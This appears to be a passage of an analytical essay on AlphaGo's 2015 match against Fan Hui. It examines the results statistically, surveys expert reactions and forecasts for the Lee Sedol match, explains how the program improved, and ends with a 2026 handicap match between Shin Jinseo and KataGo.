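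Fan chose the time limits in advance. In the formal games, played in the mornings, each player had an hour and then three periods of 30 seconds. Once the hour ran out, a player who took more than 30 seconds over a move used up a period, and a player who used up all three lost the game. The informal games, played in the afternoons, had only the 30-second periods. Fan and DeepMind agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

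| Date | Black, formal | Winner, formal | Black, informal | Winner, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | Fan Hui | AlphaGo, by 2.5 points | Fan Hui | Fan Hui, by resignation |
| 6 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo | AlphaGo, by resignation |
| 7 October | Fan Hui | AlphaGo, by resignation | Fan Hui | AlphaGo, by resignation |
| 8 October | AlphaGo | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo | AlphaGo, by resignation |
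| 9 October | Fan Hui | AlphaGo, by resignation | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, by resignation |

Manning gives the margin in the first game as 1.5 points, but Silver and colleagues' figure of 2.5 fits the rules better. Chinese scoring counts a player's stones as well as territory, so the two totals normally add up to 361, the number of points on the board, and therefore differ by an odd number. With a komi of 7.5, White can then win by 2.5 points but not by 1.5.

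In that game Fan used up his hour and reached his last 30-second period, while AlphaGo used about 45 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds a move, four times its allowance in the tournament. Fan thought he would do better with longer time limits. AlphaGo's fast play also handicapped him by leaving him less time to think during its turns.

### What ten games can establish

If AlphaGo had a fixed probability p of winning each game against Fan, its five wins in five games give an exact 95% confidence interval for p of 48% to 100%. At the lower end p⁵ = 0.025, so with any smaller p AlphaGo would win all five games less than 2.5% of the time. The formal match alone therefore does not quite rule out equal strength, although an equal opponent would lose 5–0 in only one match in 32. Over all ten games, AlphaGo's eight wins give an interval of 44% to 97%.

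These intervals assume the games were independent, which is only roughly true. The openings of the fourth and fifth formal games had already appeared in informal ones, so Fan had some chance to learn from experience.

The ten games are too few to show whether faster play helped or hurt AlphaGo. Fan's two wins in the faster, informal games therefore don't establish that AlphaGo was weaker at speed, or that Fan was wrong about the time limits. If the limits had made no difference and AlphaGo's two losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22% of the time.

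The Elo ratings seem to give a more precise answer. The distributed version's 3,140 was 232 points above Fan's 2,908. By the usual formula, its chance of winning a game was

1/(1 + 10^(−232/400)) = 0.79

and its chance of winning five in a row was 0.79⁵, or about 31%. A 5–0 result was therefore unsurprising at these ratings, though far from certain. Over ten games the formula predicts 7.9 wins, almost exactly the eight that AlphaGo had.

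The formula printed in the Nature paper uses e^x where the usual formula has a power of ten. The printed version would give 64% for a gap of 230 points, but Silver and colleagues equate that gap with 79%. The usual formula, which Balduzzi and colleagues also give, matches the 79% figure, so the printed version is probably a slip.

The match helped to determine the ratings, so their close agreement with its result is not an independent check. Silver and colleagues added all ten games to the tournament data, ignoring the different time limits, and fixed the scale by setting Fan's rating at 2,908. Fan had played nobody else in the data, so the gap between him and AlphaGo came almost entirely from these ten games. Eight wins in ten correspond to a gap of 241 points, close to the published 232. The interval of 44% to 97% for AlphaGo's win rate would put it anywhere from about 40 points below Fan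 to about 635 points above him. An error in this gap would shift all the programs' ratings without changing the differences between them.

Fan's rating was uncertain too. Silver and colleagues took it from Go Ratings in November 2015, when the site had few recent games to base it on. The site now puts him at 3,020 to 3,028 from December 2013 to December 2014. The difference of more than 100 points from the rating they used may be partly due to changes to the whole scale since 2015.

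The tournament gives a rough estimate of AlphaGo's level, independent of the match. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, and the handicap games put single-machine AlphaGo about four dan above it. That would place AlphaGo just beyond 9 dan, the top amateur grade, and at the start of the professional grades on Silver and colleagues' chart of human ranks. The estimate assumes that the KGS and tournament versions of Crazy Stone were equally strong, and that AlphaGo's advantage over programs would carry over to people.

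## What experts made of the games and what they expected against Lee Sedol

Many strong players judged AlphaGo's moves after DeepMind released the records of its five formal games against Fan Hui on 27 January 2016. The match against Lee Sedol was six weeks away, and the October 2015 games were the only public evidence of how the program played against people.

### The player and the referee

In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a set of interviews from *Nature*, Fan Hui recalled that he had expected to win. After losing a quiet first game, he fought more, but he lost the other four as well. He said that people make very big mistakes when they get tired or want too badly to win, whereas the program was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall". If nobody had told him it was a computer, he said, he might have thought it was a real person who was a little strange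 but very strong.

Toby Manning, the referee, had also expected Fan to win. According to the British Go Journal, he had played AlphaGo before the match and lost by about 17 points. He noticed a couple of elementary errors and wasn't convinced the program was as strong as a professional, though he allowed that it might have been playing safe because it was ahead. The match changed his impression. He told *Nature* that other Go software makes sensible moves and then "suddenly loses the plot", but in these games he couldn't tell human from machine by the moves. The only differences he noticed were AlphaGo's use of time and its reluctance to start fights.

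Manning knew all along which player was the program. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, first played through the records without knowing this, and he couldn't tell either. He said this was not too surprising for a program that had learned from human games.

### Mistakes on both sides

Manning discussed the formal games with Fan and with Aja Huang. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and secretary general of the International Go Federation, later added comments. The resulting report, Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, finds serious errors by both players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 45 was a mistake. According to the longer version in the British Go Journal, Fan could have captured six stones and built a very strong wall, but he pushed along the top instead. At move 62 he passed up another move that might have made the game easy.

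He came closer still in the third game. AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return. At move 60, which Manning calls "particularly crass", it tried for something in a corner where White could not live, and Fan gained a good deal. A simple jump at move 65 should then have won Fan the game. He played a more ambitious diagonal move instead, AlphaGo punished it, and he made things worse by failing to make a group safe. He was so upset that he had to go out for a walk.

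The Chinese professional Tang Yi thought that Fan missed an opportunity at move 75 of the fifth game and should have played it where he placed his stone eight moves later. Manning's account of this stage may describe the same mistake. AlphaGo was threatening to break through Fan's wall, and Fan answered with a move that Manning calls a total waste.

If these judgements are right, Fan had good chances in at least two of the games he lost, and the 5–0 score made him look weaker than the games did. That fits the published ratings, by which he would be expected to win about one game in five. But the judgements came from people, and Manning warned that his report might contain errors because he had not recorded every detail at the time.

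Other commentators were kinder to AlphaGo. The Finnish player Antti Törmänen reviewed most of the first game and suggested that two of Fan's moves, 85 and 95, might be mistakes, but he did not question any of AlphaGo's. Go programmers discussed his comments in a mailing-list thread that began with Coulom's *Game Over* (2016). One programmer, who thought Fan was White when White was actually AlphaGo, noticed that Törmänen praised only White's moves and suggested that people might be undervaluing AlphaGo's play.

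Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan professional who had lost to MoGo in 2008 after giving it nine stones, had the most to say against the program. In SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016), he described its style as gentle, patient and rather slow. He thought its main weakness was that it did not understand the value of sente, the initiative a player keeps by making moves the opponent has to answer. He also thought it relied too much on common patterns and sometimes made high-level moves at the wrong time. But he credited it with accurate reading, meaning the calculation of sequences, and with a lack of fear. In the last game it had made a bold choice that he thought many people would have avoided.

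Some of this gentleness came from how AlphaGo worked. Its value network and its rollouts both counted only wins and losses, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by twenty. When AlphaGo was safely ahead, gaining more territory had no value in itself, and a less risky move could be better. In the second game, for example, Liu Xing and Zhao Shouxun, who analysed it for a Chinese Go channel, pointed out that AlphaGo could have captured a group of Fan's stones with move 135. It let the group live, which may have been the safer way to win. Diamond also noticed that AlphaGo played conservatively when it was well ahead and aggressively when it was behind. Move 60 in the third game can't be excused as safe play, though, because AlphaGo was losing at the time.

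### How strong they thought it was

Top players in Asia mostly rated AlphaGo below professional level, despite its win over Fan Hui. Lee Sedol rated it a top amateur and thought he could give it one or two handicap stones. Two leading Chinese professionals, Ke Jie and Mi Yuting, compared it to a candidate for professional status, very close to professional level. Shi Yue, also from China, thought it had already reached that level.

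These opinions differ less than they seem to, because the lowest professional grades are next to the top amateur ones. They also fit the tournament results, which put the single-machine version at about the start of the professional grades. Players who knew how far Fan was from the top of the game did not take his 5–0 loss as proof that AlphaGo was much stronger than that. Ke Jie called AlphaGo's strength in October limited and was more troubled by its ability to keep learning.

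### The case for Lee Sedol

Most of the doubts about the coming match came from the difference in strength between Fan and Lee. Thomas Hsiang, a vice president of the International Go Federation, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo was clearly stronger than Fan but that Lee would be a much harder challenge. Strength varied widely even among players of the highest grade, 9P. Myungwan Kim, a 9P himself, said in American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016) that it made him sad that the program might beat him, but he did not think it could beat Lee.

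A second reason to expect Lee to win was that AlphaGo had made errors that Fan failed to exploit but Lee presumably would. Assuming the program did not improve significantly by March, Kim thought it would probably need a handicap and said of an AlphaGo victory that "it's not going to happen."

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved draughts, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that had learned to play very well very quickly but had not played much. He said that experience had mattered a lot in chess and draughts. Deep Blue's line of programs had begun beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and needed another eight years to beat Kasparov. He thought AlphaGo might catch up with the best people within a year or two, but he would bet on the human in March. The analogy was weak in one respect, since AlphaGo's training had included tens of millions of games, far more than any person could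 play, but it did lack experience against players of Lee's class.

Lee said in DW's *AI program beats champion at Go* (2016) that he had heard the program was surprisingly strong and improving, but he was confident that he could win, "at least this time".

Hajin Lee was less sure. After studying four of the games, she said that AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan, though she couldn't tell by how much, and she doubted that it could match the world's top professionals. She later told *Nature* that each side had a 50% chance, explaining that she had since heard more about the program and was amazed at its strength.

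DeepMind's staff were hopeful but did not promise a win. David Silver told *Nature* that they would be very disappointed to lose, but that people have plenty of tricks that DeepMind could not prepare the program for. In mid-February, Demis Hassabis told a scientific meeting that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance and did not realise how much it had improved. The remark, from the news site GeekWire, appears in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*. The figure was his impression of players' opinions, not a survey result. One poster in the thread fairly objected to his confidence, on the grounds that it was harder for DeepMind to measure the program's improvement against people than against its older versions.

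### How big a jump it was

Programmers were most impressed by the value network, which they praised for its novelty. Coulom, who had taught Huang, called it the most original idea in the paper and said it seemed extremely efficient. Hideki Kato, another Go programmer, wrote that he had once imagined such a network but had not thought anyone could train it in practice. Brian Sheppard, who wrote the Scrabble program Maven, said he was blown away, having never seen a method of judging the whole board that he trusted to work inside MCTS. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo with parts removed, however, the value network contributed less to its strength than the policy network or the rollouts.

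Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy, thought the result was impressive but less sudden than the headlines suggested. He argued that comparisons of AI systems over time should allow for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's largest version ran on far more hardware than had been reported for any earlier Go program, so comparing it with Crazy Stone meant setting a huge system against a small one. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts in computer Go, while one or two worked on Facebook's program. Other programs had also begun to improve quickly with neural networks before the announcement. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend.

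His point about hardware is weaker than his point about effort. AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs even with two GPUs, but forecasters who extrapolated from the progress of hobbyists and small academic groups had no reason to expect a large, expert and well-funded team.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, wrote that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took this as evidence that progress doesn't always follow a smooth curve. He also thought it was a sign that neural networks were starting to generalise somewhat like the human brain does.

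The figure of a decade in this argument came from the Nature paper, and the forecasts behind it were few and mixed. As a rough check, the ratings put single-machine AlphaGo about four amateur dan above Crazy Stone, and the distributed version, which led by 1,211 points, about five. At the rate of one dan a year that Bostrom had given in 2014, this is four or five years of progress, nearer to Brundage's estimate than to Yudkowsky's. But progress had slowed after 2012, so the jump was larger when measured against those last few years. Either way, AlphaGo made the gain at once, so Yudkowsky was right that progress was not smooth. The ratings could not settle whether the networks resembled the brain.

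### The result in March

AlphaGo Lee played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. After the second game, Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote that the shock in Go circles was palpable, because the top professionals, including Lee, had expected humans to win overwhelmingly. Yuandong Tian, who had worked on Facebook's Go program, recalled in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) that many people had thought computers would need another 10 to 30 years.

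Lee, Kim and Schaeffer had all picked the wrong winner. Schaeffer was right that AlphaGo might catch up, but his estimate of a year or two was too cautious. The program did so less than two months after *Nature* published his forecast. Kim's condition also matters, because the program had improved significantly.

The score allows a comparison between Hajin Lee's 50% and the figure of 5% that Hassabis attributed to most players. Suppose AlphaGo had the same chance p of winning each of the five games. Its chance of winning at least three would be

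10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 5% when p is 0.19. With p at 0.5, AlphaGo would win four or more games 19% of the time. With p at 0.19 it would do so about once in 180 matches. The result was therefore some 34 times more likely on Hajin Lee's forecast than on the pessimistic one. A single match can't show that 50% was the right number, and a higher one would have done better still, but it counts heavily against 5%.

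### What the doubters could not see

The players who studied the October games were judging a program that DeepMind had already begun to replace. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero lists the main differences between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

The most important change was probably in how DeepMind trained the value network. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games in which the RL policy network chose moves without any search. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind used fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself. Search produces better moves, so the results of these games were a better guide to who was winning. DeepMind then repeated the process several times. Each better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program produced better games to train the next value network.

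DeepMind also enlarged the networks from 192 filters per layer to 256 and trained them for longer. The extra size slowed them down less than it would have in October, because AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs, chips Google had designed for neural networks, which evaluated positions faster than the GPUs had.

In DeepMind's later tournament, at 5 seconds a move, AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Fan 3,144. With a gap of 595 points, the newer version should win about 97% of games between them. The gap may overstate the improvement against people, because self-play ratings are generally unreliable, but it is consistent with Lee Sedol having been right about the October version. By Silver and colleagues' conversion, one or two stones are worth roughly 230 to 460 points. If Lee was that much stronger than AlphaGo Fan, a gain of 595 points was enough to overtake him.

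The match score gives a similar estimate. AlphaGo's four wins in five games correspond to a lead of 241 Elo points over Lee, which would put the October version about 354 points behind him, or one and a half stones. Five games are too few to settle the figure, since the 95% interval for AlphaGo's lead over Lee runs from about −160 to more than 900 points. Lee was mistaken to expect AlphaGo to be about as strong in March as it had been in October, but nothing in the March result shows that he had misjudged the games he saw.

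Little of the information needed to predict the match against Lee Sedol was public. Hassabis had said that the program was improving, but DeepMind had released no newer games, and outsiders could not check how much a gain in self-play would improve its results against a professional.

### Which criticisms survived

The March match against Lee gave reason to reconsider several complaints about AlphaGo's style. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, found the program more aggressive than it had been against Fan, and the professional Cho Hanseung thought it had improved greatly. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blunder that gave Lee a chance, but An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, suggested that such a slack move might be better read as a "declaration of victory". In the middle of that game, commentators could not say who was ahead, while AlphaGo's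 estimate of its own winning chances was already high. Because experts could misjudge such positions, their views of AlphaGo's quiet moves in October also deserve some caution.

The errors that lost AlphaGo material or position are harder to explain away. Move 60 of the third game was a bad move even though the program's successor was stronger, and that successor, AlphaGo Lee, could still go badly wrong. In the fourth game against Lee it made a mistake at move 79, took several moves to detect that it was losing, and then played poorly. Silver had feared something similar in January, that a strong human would find a position for which self-play had not prepared the program. The doubters were also right that Fan was much weaker than Lee, and that beating Fan did not mean AlphaGo would beat Lee.

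### The best players and programs in 2026

In February 2016 Lee thought he could give AlphaGo a handicap of one or two stones. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against the open-source program KataGo and won a three-game match 2–1.

The two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and was not allowed to calculate during his turns, a restriction AlphaGo did not have against Fan. Shin lost the first game heavily. He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing a long opening sequence that used up much of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

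Shin won the decider by 11.5 points, again by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on South Korean reports, says that KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at the same two-stone handicap and that observers would have counted even one win for Shin as a success. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap.
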